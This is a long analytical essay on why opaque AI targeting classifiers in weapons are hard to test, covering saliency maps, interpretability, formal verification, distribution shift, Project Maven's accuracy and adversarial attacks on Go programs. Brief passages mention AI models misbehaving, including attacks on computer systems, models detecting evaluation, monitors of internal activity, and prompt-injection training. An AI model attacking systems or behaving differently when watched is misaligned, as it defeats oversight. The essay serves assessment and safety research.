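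Porter and colleagues argue that testers also need to know what makes the system's behaviour change from one situation to another, because there are far too many situations to try them all and testers must generalise from the ones they try. Aerodynamics gives them that knowledge for an aircraft, so they can fly it near the edges of its envelope and infer that it is safe in between. They have no such theory for a black box. Testers of the drone might vary the altitude, the weather and the type of tank, and find that the classifier succeeds every time. But if it relies on muddy ground, which they did not vary, they have learned little about how it will classify tanks on a paved road.

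Testers can still infer something about untested cases. The guards at the depot gate can estimate the classifier's error rate on tomorrow's vehicles without knowing what it looks for, because those vehicles come from the same traffic as the 10,000 in the log. Their estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and an enemy can change them. Holland Michel (2021) also warns in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems are liable to failures that are inevitable but that nobody can anticipate.

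Porter and colleagues also ask for less than full transparency of structure. They would prefer developers to design systems whose steps people can interpret, but they accept that testers can use test data to model how a system decides. Testers would vary the inputs systematically, form a hypothesis about which cues the system relies on, predict its response to new cases and try to prove the prediction wrong. If they suspect that the drone's classifier relies on mud, they can predict that it will miss tanks on clean concrete, then test it on photographs of such tanks. They would learn what the classifier responds to without being able to interpret most of its weights.

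For this purpose, an unexpected success is as worrying as an unexpected failure, because both show that the testers have misunderstood the system. Commanders can plan around a weakness they can predict. A readable design still needs such tests, since people may struggle to foresee what a large set of plain rules will do, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge.

Building the model from data is difficult when the weapon's own movements change what it sees. Recorded video is not enough, because a real drone might fly closer to an ambiguous object and get a view that the footage doesn't contain. Testers could use a simulator, but to check that it is realistic they must know which features of the world matter to the system, which is what they wanted to learn from the simulator. Live trials avoid this circularity, but they are expensive, and someone must first judge the system safe enough to try.

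The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Durán wants evidence about how people built a system as well as its scores, and Porter and colleagues rely heavily on tests of behaviour. They differ on whether testers must also be able to explain what drives the system's decisions. Some work still puts transparency first, such as *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025). A good record in tests can justify using the drone's classifier in similar conditions. Anyone who wants to use it somewhere new without testing it there needs to know which cues it uses and whether they will still be reliable.

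### Trained animals and their handlers

Soldiers already work with combat assault dogs, which Wood points out are opaque to their handlers, even though a handler can usually predict what the dog will do. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do, but Wood expects the handler to predict this particular dog better. Wood's own Labrador, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniff, including one for when he thinks there might be food and another for when he knows there is. A stranger just sees a dog sniffing. A written guide wouldn't help the stranger much, because a description such as "faster than usual" is useless to someone who doesn't know how Buddy usually sniffs.

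Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers should be handlers of opaque weapons rather than users. Handlers would take part in the weapon's training, learn about the data and the weapon's mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether using the weapon was lawful and take responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than transparency, though explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well. If the proposal works, it reduces opacity of behaviour for the handler but not opacity of structure.

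In support, Wood cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Humans could in principle understand everything about the ship's combat system, and Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines and between units. The case is good evidence that a readable system can still contribute to a disaster, but it doesn't show that familiarity would make an unreadable one safe.

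Wood calls the proposal a sketch and concedes that familiarity may not translate directly into an ability to predict. Pet owners don't always predict their animals well, and handlers would also need some technical knowledge. An army could test the idea by asking handlers and outsiders to predict how the classifier will label new pictures, then comparing how often each group was right.

Wood also describes how machines differ from dogs. A dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, while a machine may fail because of a programming error, jamming or doctored training data. A fault in networked software can also spread to many weapons, whereas a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. Handlers may also grow too fond of machines that commanders may need to sacrifice. One soldier, for example, ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests pairing soldiers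 with the software and loading it into a vehicle or drone just before a mission, so that they keep the same partner if the hardware is lost.

Other differences weaken the comparison further. A frightened dog often shows its fear before it bites, whereas the classifier can give a puddle a high score with no other sign of trouble. Porter and colleagues note that basic mental structures are fairly similar across species, but that machines can make decisions in completely different ways from one another. Experience with dogs therefore helps a handler with a new dog, while experience with one classifier may mislead them about the next. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. A handler's knowledge of the system could go out of date just as quickly. But handlers of identical copies can pool what they learn.

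The comparison holds best when a handler works with the same model for a long time, sees its mistakes and can overrule it. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose opaque software flags an unarmed person as a threat, but someone checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing happens. If the same software controlled an autonomous weapon, it could attack that person before anyone checked. They concede that users may be unable to prevent such mistakes by limiting where they deploy the weapon, because opacity can hide which mistakes are possible.

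A handler has even less control over a one-way drone without a radio link, and less information about what it does. The handler can use familiarity with the drone to decide whether to launch it, but cannot call it back. The drone sends back no pictures, so a handler whose drone hits a civilian truck may never find out and learn from the mistake.

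## How far can looking inside a model replace testing it?

A handler whose drone sends back no pictures would like to know before launch how its classifier will behave. Researchers have had the most success examining small networks whose inputs are a few physical measurements. A computer can prove some claims about how such a network behaves on every input in a given range, which no number of tests could do. For a network that takes images as input, looking inside mostly helps testers decide what to test.

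### Highlighting the pixels that matter

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). It has since also turned to guarantees of AI capability. An early briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), set out work on models that are easier to explain, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of explanation. A progress report of the same title (Gunning, 2017) listed questions that users have for an AI system, such as "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" The second question matters most to a weapons assessor, but most explanations of image classifiers concern a single decision that the model has already made.

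A common type is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the score. The simplest version uses much the same arithmetic as training, but the computer leaves the weights alone and works out how the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter:

importance of a pixel = slope of the score with respect to that pixel's brightness

Suppose brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the drone's "armoured vehicle" score by 0.002, a slope of 0.2. Brightening another pixel by the same amount raises it by only 0.00001, a slope of 0.001. A saliency map shows the first pixel as bright and the second as dark. If the map's bright pixels lie on the mud around a tank rather than on the tank, testers have probably found a flaw.

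These maps tend to look speckled, so researchers developed methods that produce cleaner ones. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the same picture. GradCAM computes slopes for a late layer of the network instead of for the pixels, which gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation throws away negative slopes as it works back from the score to the pixels, and its maps show crisp outlines of objects.

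A saliency map with a crisp outline is not necessarily a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. In one experiment, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each step. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so its map should look different from the trained network's. In another experiment, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess at new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

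Plain slopes and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any learned model. On the drone, such a map could trace the outline of a tank even if the classifier had learned nothing about tanks. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency wanted users to trust AI systems "appropriately", but a map like this could easily make a handler trust the classifier too much.

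Some methods fell in between. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes of the network's output as a picture fades in from a blank one. After the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, people could still make out a bird in the resulting map, but it no longer showed correctly which pixels counted for "bird" and which against. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people cannot judge these maps by eye.

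Later experiments complicated these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the slopes unmodified respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the pictures. When each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The same paper notes that nobody knows what a correct map looks like in general. A method that fails on one set of pictures may therefore be useful on another, and passing does not guarantee that its maps won't mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, which is closer to what a targeting drone has to do.

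Even a faithful map shows only where the classifier is sensitive. If the map highlights the turret, the classifier may be responding to its shape, its colour or its shadow. The map also does not show how the classifier will respond to pictures the drone has yet to take. It is most useful as a source of hypotheses, such as that the classifier relies on mud, which testers can then check on new pictures.

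### Working out the mechanisms

Interpretability researchers look for mechanisms that operate across many inputs. In the drone's classifier, they might find one combination of neurons that responds to a tank's tracks and another that responds to mud. They could then suppress the mud combination and see whether the classifier's scores for tanks in muddy fields fall. If they could do this for everything the classifier detects, testers would know which cues it relies on and could predict where it will fail much better.

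Much of the current work is on language models, so it bears more directly on planning tools than on the drone. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe recent progress with the Jacobian lens, a method for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A language model passes text through many layers before it produces a word. The lens translates the numbers at a middle layer into words, using measurements of how small changes in those numbers affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts. For example, if an officer asks a planning tool for a route to the nearest airfield with enough fuel, the lens might show the name of an airfield before the tool has written anything.

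Some positions in a text contribute mostly noise to that average. An improved version sorts the model's internal states into clusters, computes separate slopes for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey caution that the result is preliminary. An assessor could use a lens to detect a planning tool considering a hospital as a target. If the word "hospital" did not appear in the lens's output, that would be weak evidence that the tool had not considered one, because the lens may have missed it.

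*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

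One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate cases where models misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems. An armed force might want a similar investigation after a planning tool recommended an unlawful strike.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had similarly turned away from what Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calls "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now picks problems where it can measure whether a method helps. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model can tell that someone is evaluating it. In that research, activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal values as it runs, gave better results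 than more complex methods.

These teams have full access to their companies' models and a great deal of computing power. If they have put off a complete account, a military test centre with a supplier's finished model should not plan on having such an account soon. A vehicle classifier is far smaller than a leading language model and may be easier to analyse, but a partial account that is right about tracks and mud could still omit the cue that leads the classifier to mistake a puddle for a tank. Inspection can also miss behaviour that someone planted during training.

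### Proving that an output stays within bounds

A computer can sometimes prove that a network obeys a rule without anyone understanding how the network works. Many networks consist largely of neurons, or nodes, that pass on their total if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input, two such nodes and one output. With slightly different weights, a network of that shape could calculate:

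first node = max(0, x)

second node = max(0, −x)

y = first node + second node

Suppose x is a sensor reading between −1 and 1, and y is a steering command that must never exceed 1.2. A tester could try a thousand values of x without finding a violation, but infinitely many values would remain untested.

A quick way to cover them all is to calculate with ranges. If x lies between −1 and 1, each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because 2 is more than 1.2. The estimate is too loose, since it allows both nodes to reach 1 at once, which can't happen. The computer therefore splits the problem in two:

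- If x is 0 or more, the second node gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is less than 0, the first node gives 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every possible x, so y never exceeds 1.2. If the limit had been 0.8, the same method would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.9. Unless the computer runs out of time, the engineers learn either that the rule always holds or where it fails.

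The main difficulty is time. Each node can be on or off, so a network with 300 nodes has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues avoided checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Their program starts with trial values that may break the on/off rule at some nodes, corrects them one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

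Katz and colleagues tried the program on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 nodes each. A network takes in measurements such as the speed and course of the drone and of an approaching aircraft, and advises the drone to carry on or turn. The researchers proved, among other things, that the advice will always be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and that this advice will never appear if the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

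Progress since then has been fast. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 such programs. One set of problems tested ten rules for ACAS Xu. Four rules applied to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which made 186 queries. When researchers first worked on these queries, some took days and others never finished. In the 2026 contest, three programs each settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per query, proving that the rule held in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

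The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the contest, or about 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The winner's results varied a great deal by task:

| Task of the network | What may vary | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 measurements | 186 | 139 | 47 |
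| Keeping a simulated quadcopter stable | 6 measurements | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Naming objects in photographs | From one pixel value to all 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Naming indoor objects | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Reading traffic signs | All pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The network for photographs has 138 million weights, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. But the table doesn't rank the networks by safety, because the people who proposed each task chose how much the inputs could vary, and some removed easy queries. The traffic-sign results are still a warning, because two of the three networks read more than 95% of German signs correctly, yet a small change to the pixels could change the answer in at least 36 of the 45 queries.

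The quadcopter is the most encouraging example for weapons. A developer could use similar proofs to show that a steering network returns a drone to stable flight from any state within a certain range. However, the quadcopter proofs apply to a small network that approximates the aircraft's motion, so engineers still have to fly a real quadcopter to find out whether the approximation is good enough.

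The proving programs also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They would like future programs to supply proofs that others can check. Rounding also causes errors, as it did in the Patriot. Many of the programs treat the computer's arithmetic as exact, so an output that stays just within its limit in the proof could cross it on the drone. If developers round the weights to fit the drone's computer, they need to prove the rule for the rounded version.

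### Why nobody can state the claim about trucks

Someone assessing the drone would most like a proof that it never misclassifies a civilian truck. A proving program needs a condition on the output and a description of the inputs that the claim covers. The condition is easy to state, because it only requires the score to stay below the threshold. The description would have to pick out, from all possible grids of brightness values, exactly those that show a civilian truck. Nobody can write such a description, which would itself be a perfect truck detector and could replace the model on the drone.

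Giving a range for each pixel doesn't help. A truck may be white, black or in shadow, and may appear anywhere in the frame, so any pixel in a picture of a truck can take almost any value. Ranges wide enough to include all those pictures would include nearly every possible picture, including pictures of tanks. The claim would then be false, because the classifier is supposed to give tanks high scores.

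Engineers therefore prove something much narrower. They take one photograph of a truck and show that the classifier still labels it "truck" if no pixel changes by more than, say, 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but nearly all of them look the same to a person. It does not cover the same truck from another angle or with a crane on its back. Proofs about camera movement are similarly narrow. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a shift of 0.00001 metres for the indoor objects in the competition. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in half a millionth of a second.

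Developers can train networks so that their behaviour is easier to prove, but the networks become less accurate. The competition report covers networks that sort small pictures into ten categories, including trucks. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2 steps per pixel labelled 84% of new pictures correctly, and a program could prove tolerance for 66%. When developers trained the same type of network to tolerate 8 steps, it labelled 57% correctly, and the program could prove tolerance for 35%.

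Another option is to describe pictures with fewer numbers. One task in the competition used a generator, a learned model that draws a vehicle on a road from five numbers. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. Engineers can give ranges for the five numbers, and the program then tries to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly from the resulting pictures. Of 21 such queries, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12. For the drone, a generator might vary a truck's angle, colour and load, and the proof would then be much closer to the claim an assessor wants. But it would cover only the trucks that the generator can draw, and someone would have to compare those with real pictures to find out whether they resemble the trucks on a particular road.

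### Models that people can read

Engineers can also avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to read. At the depot gate, for example, the army could replace the camera with a scale and a sensor that detects tracks, and then learn a rule from past traffic:

if weight is over 12 tonnes and the vehicle has tracks, then armoured; otherwise truck

An engineer can see from this rule that it will miss wheeled armoured carriers and flag large excavators, without having to drive either over the scale. Reading the model has replaced that test, although the army still needs to test the sensors.

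The drone receives only pixels. A readable rule about individual pixels would be useless, because a tank can appear anywhere in the picture. A rule about tracks and turrets would be readable, but the drone would need a learned model to find them. That model would be as opaque as the original classifier, though testers could measure its errors separately.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) offers partial transparency with HiT, an image classifier designed so that people can trace its decisions to patches of the picture. A simplified model of this kind might call a vehicle armoured if its patches total more than 3 points, and give 2.0 for tracks, 1.5 for a turret and 0.8 for muddy ground, a total of 4.3. The scores show that mud counts towards the result and that the vehicle would be called armoured without it. In its developers' tests, randomising HiT's weights changed its saliency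 maps considerably, as it should. But it is still as hard as before to tell how the network arrives at 0.8 points for a patch of mud.

A readable model is often almost as accurate as an unreadable one when the inputs are a few meaningful measurements, as at the gate. With pictures, the loss of accuracy can be larger. A model that only adds up patches, for instance, cannot give extra weight to a barrel and a turret appearing together. Even a small loss matters on a road with few armoured vehicles. Suppose a readable classifier misses 10% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 5% of trucks for them. On the road with 20 armoured vehicles and 980 trucks, it would mark 18 armoured vehicles and 49 trucks for attack, compared with 19 and about 20 for the original classifier. An army that chose the readable model for safety could therefore kill more than twice as many truck drivers.

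That comparison assumes both models keep their error rates in the field. If the original classifier relies on mud, its advantage may disappear when the fighting moves to paved roads. An engineer could notice the points for mud in the readable model and remove them before anyone flew the drone. The army would still have to test both models on paved roads to know which makes fewer mistakes there.

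## Why do good test results fail to carry over to the battlefield?

A test score predicts how a model will do in the field only if the field resembles the test, and in war it often doesn't. Engineers call this problem distribution shift: the data a model was trained or tested on differ from what it meets in use. For the drone, the shift could be snow, a new camera, a type of truck missing from the training pictures, or a road with fewer tanks on it. A simple sum shows where it can do damage:

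share of vehicles classified wrongly = (share armoured × miss rate) + (share trucks × false engagement rate)

Both error rates can rise if vehicles look different from those in the test. The shares can change even if the vehicles look the same.

### The Air Force's missile test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

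Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. To measure it, testers collect all the answers to which the model gave, say, 90% confidence and count how many were correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 90 in 100 would be. If Simpson's 90% was the program's average confidence, it was overconfident by 65 percentage points:

0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65

Good calibration would have made the low accuracy much less dangerous, because the program could have reported low confidence and left the decision to a person. Raising the confidence threshold for an attack doesn't help much when wrong answers score as high as right ones. Training does little to lower a model's confidence on unfamiliar pictures, since it only adjusts the scores for the pictures in the training set.

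Defense One does not report the model, the number of images or the score under the original conditions. Simpson's remark could also mean that the program was highly confident in 90% of its answers, which is a different measurement. It is also unclear how well guessing would have done. If the program had to choose among four types of missile, 25% would be no better than chance. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this account does not show which of them caused the failure. Defense One describes an experiment, although Air Force Times has since described the 25% as a score "in real conditions".

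### Changing one thing at a time

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of angle. Shaya trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken at downward angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. A network trained only on 15° images recognised 88% of vehicles at that angle, but 55% at 30°, 41% at 45° and 22% at 60°. Guessing would give 2.5%. A change of angle alone can therefore cause a drop in accuracy as large as the Air Force's, at least in radar images.

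Shaya also tested whether the networks were recognising vehicles at all. On MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for over 25 years, a network scored 99%. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network again. It still scored 73%, because it could often identify a vehicle's type from the surrounding ground.

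A network trained on radar images of vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil scored 97% on new images from those scenes, but 23% on images from a factory, a city and a wood. When Shaya blanked out everything except a square around the vehicle, the score on the factory, city and wood images rose to 31%. The background had caused some of the errors, but most of the drop remained without it, so the vehicles themselves must also have looked different in the images.

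Filling only some of the gaps in the training data can make a network less accurate on the gaps that remain. In another experiment, 30 types of vehicle had training images at both 15° and 60°, while the other ten had them only at 15°. At 60°, the network recognised just 9% of those ten types, compared with 22% when no type had any 60° training images. It labelled nearly 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types. Apparently it had learned that a steep view meant one of the types it had seen from that angle. Similarly, engineers who add winter pictures of tanks but not of trucks could teach the drone's classifier that snow indicates a tank.

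Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, but the study counts labels and reports no confidence scores. It therefore supports Simpson's finding about accuracy better than the one about confidence.

### What is known about Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, has used learned models to find objects in drone footage since 2017. Most of the public accuracy figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the programme in 2026. She gave some of them in an interview with The Wire China, and The Economist quoted others in its review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The Kyiv Independent repeated Bloomberg's figures for tanks in 2024. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an early and much more favourable figure.

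| Setting | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One week into the first combat trials | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, 2024 | About 60% (soldiers: 84%) | The Kyiv Independent |
| Tanks in snow, 2024 | 30% | The Kyiv Independent |

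The pattern fits distribution shift well. Models that had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground failed against green jungle, and in Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or tanks with their turrets blown off. The numbers are rough, since none of these accounts explains exactly what "accuracy" measured, and the 2024 figures are probably for older models than the ones now in use.

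It is also hard to say whether people would do better. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. People sometimes miss things that a model finds. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven detected him in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video.

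A system's accuracy at finding vehicles does not show who is inside them, so a correct detection can still lead to an attack on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

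### When targets are rare

Accuracy can also mislead when nothing about the vehicles' appearance has changed. The readable classifier considered earlier as a replacement for the drone's original one finds 90% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of trucks. Suppose testers try it on 1,000 vehicles, half of them armoured. It flags 450 armoured vehicles and 25 trucks:

450 ÷ (450 + 25) ≈ 95% of alarms are right

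Then the army sends it to a road where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured. Out of 1,000 vehicles it flags 9 of the 10 armoured ones and about 50 of the 990 trucks:

9 ÷ (9 + 50) ≈ 15% of alarms are right

The classifier's error rates have not changed, but about five in six of its alarms are now false. For 95% of its alarms on this road to be correct again, engineers would have to cut the share of trucks it flags from 5% to about 0.05%.

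Its confidence scores also become inaccurate. Suppose a score of 0.95 was well calibrated in the balanced test, so that vehicles with that score included 19 armoured ones for every truck. On the road, trucks outnumber armoured vehicles by 99 to 1, so the same score now goes to 19 armoured vehicles for every 99 trucks, and the probability that a vehicle with that score is armoured falls to about 16%. Engineers can correct the scores with simple arithmetic if they know the share of armoured vehicles, but that share may change within hours, for instance when refugees start to leave a town.

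This may explain why early reports about Maven seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine put its accuracy at about 80%, while *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. Both can be true if the objects it was meant to detect were rare.

A person can filter out false alarms only by checking each one properly. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. An officer quoted by Kraus said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

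### An enemy chooses the hard cases

Unlike snow, an enemy deliberately looks for whatever makes a classifier fail. Suppose the drone's original classifier finds 95% of the tanks in a test, but only 40% of those under a certain kind of net. Only 2% of the test tanks are under such nets, so this weakness appears in the test data but hardly affects the average. If the enemy notices it and puts that net over every tank, the classifier will find only 40% of them. Decoys exploit the opposite error by drawing attacks towards things that merely look like tanks.

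Camouflage already limits automatic targeting by drones in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers it effective for large offensive operations against targets without camouflage. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate rather than a measurement, though a manufacturer has little reason to understate how well the technology works.

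The clearest measurements of what a determined opponent can do come from the board game Go, in which players use stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program played many games against KataGo and could run a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not see the weights.

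The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a fixed rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. When they trained a new attacker against the protected version, it learned a better method of getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

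KataGo normally looks ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players. The table gives the ring attack's win rates, including against later versions that the developers had tried to fix. *Beyond the Board* reports the results for December 2023.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
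|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, repaired | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, repaired | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, repaired | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, repaired | New | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, repaired | New | 65,536 | 27% |

Some of these rates come from only 40 or 50 games, but the overall pattern is clear. The attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs, and its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

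KataGo's developers repaired it by starting a small share of its training games from positions in the middle of the trick. This stopped the original attacker completely, but not a retrained one. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three more thorough defences: extra training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of network. The extra training again reduced the original attacker's win rate to zero. After retraining with 8% of the computing power spent on that defence, the attacker won 92% of games using only a slight variant of the old trick. The other two defences also failed, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

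### What carries over from Go to weapons

KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it regularly, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A long record against ordinary opponents is therefore poor evidence of how a system will perform against an opponent who studies it. A repair that defeats every known version of a trick may still fail against the next one, so testers who show that a retrained classifier works against one kind of net have learned little about how it will perform against others.

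An enemy may also be able to get the access that the Go researchers had. Ukrainian specialists have already taken apart captured V2Us. An army that recovers a working classifier could run it on as many pictures as it liked without understanding its weights. The attack is harder without a copy. When the researchers used their attacking program, without retraining, on two other superhuman Go programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

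The win rates from attacks on Go programs do not carry over to the battlefield. Someone attacking a Go program can play an enormous number of games under exact rules and always learns who won. An army can similarly test paint and nets on a captured classifier, but camouflage that works in these tests must then work outdoors, in wind and mud, at distances the army doesn't control. The army may never find out why a particular drone missed. The drone's owner can also replace the classifier, which forces the army to start again.

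In other respects, a Go program is easier to defend than a drone's classifier. The rules of Go never change, and KataGo had trained by playing against itself until it far surpassed human players. The drone's classifier learned from pictures of vehicles whose crews mostly weren't trying to fool it, and an enemy in war can do things no rulebook lists. Looking further ahead also made KataGo harder to beat, but a small drone has little computing power or time.

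### Would more data and larger models solve this?

Developers can reply that these problems come from narrow training data and small models, and that both are improving. The best evidence for this comes from Maven in Ukraine. After its models failed there, the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the way to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models. Detection scores, which had fallen to 10–30%, began to recover. But retraining took time, and Manson points out that a commander most needs a model that already works in the opening days of a war.

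Training against attackers can help too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes language models that trained against an automated attacker, which planted malicious instructions in the material they read. The models grew fairly steadily better at resisting attacks kept out of training. This is encouraging for planning tools, which read text, but it doesn't show that an image classifier would gain as much against camouflage. Wang and colleagues thought that, with much more training of this kind, attacking KataGo might take too many resources to be practical.

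Success in combat is harder to interpret. Shield AI's president claims that munitions using the company's software hit targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. Like the hit rates of Ukrainian guidance modules, this figure doesn't show how often those targets were the right ones. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that target recognition "has not been successful" in the autonomous weapons that the US military was developing itself. Manson blamed the algorithms, late deliveries, and the difficulty of fitting the software to different drones.

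The radar experiments give the reply less support. Training at more angles did not help when the total number of training images stayed fixed. At 15° from the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 58% after training at one angle and 56% after training at three. Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. It relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs did, and it scored 17% in new scenes, compared with 23% for that network. These results count against the idea that any kind of broader training is enough. But Shaya did not test increasing the total amount of data, and both models are small by current standards, so the results do not show that much larger models would fail in the same way.

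Even a very large collection of pictures has gaps where the enemy has kept something hidden. Defense One notes that pedestrians are easy to photograph from every side, while Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder. Developers can fill some gaps with artificial images if these are realistic enough.

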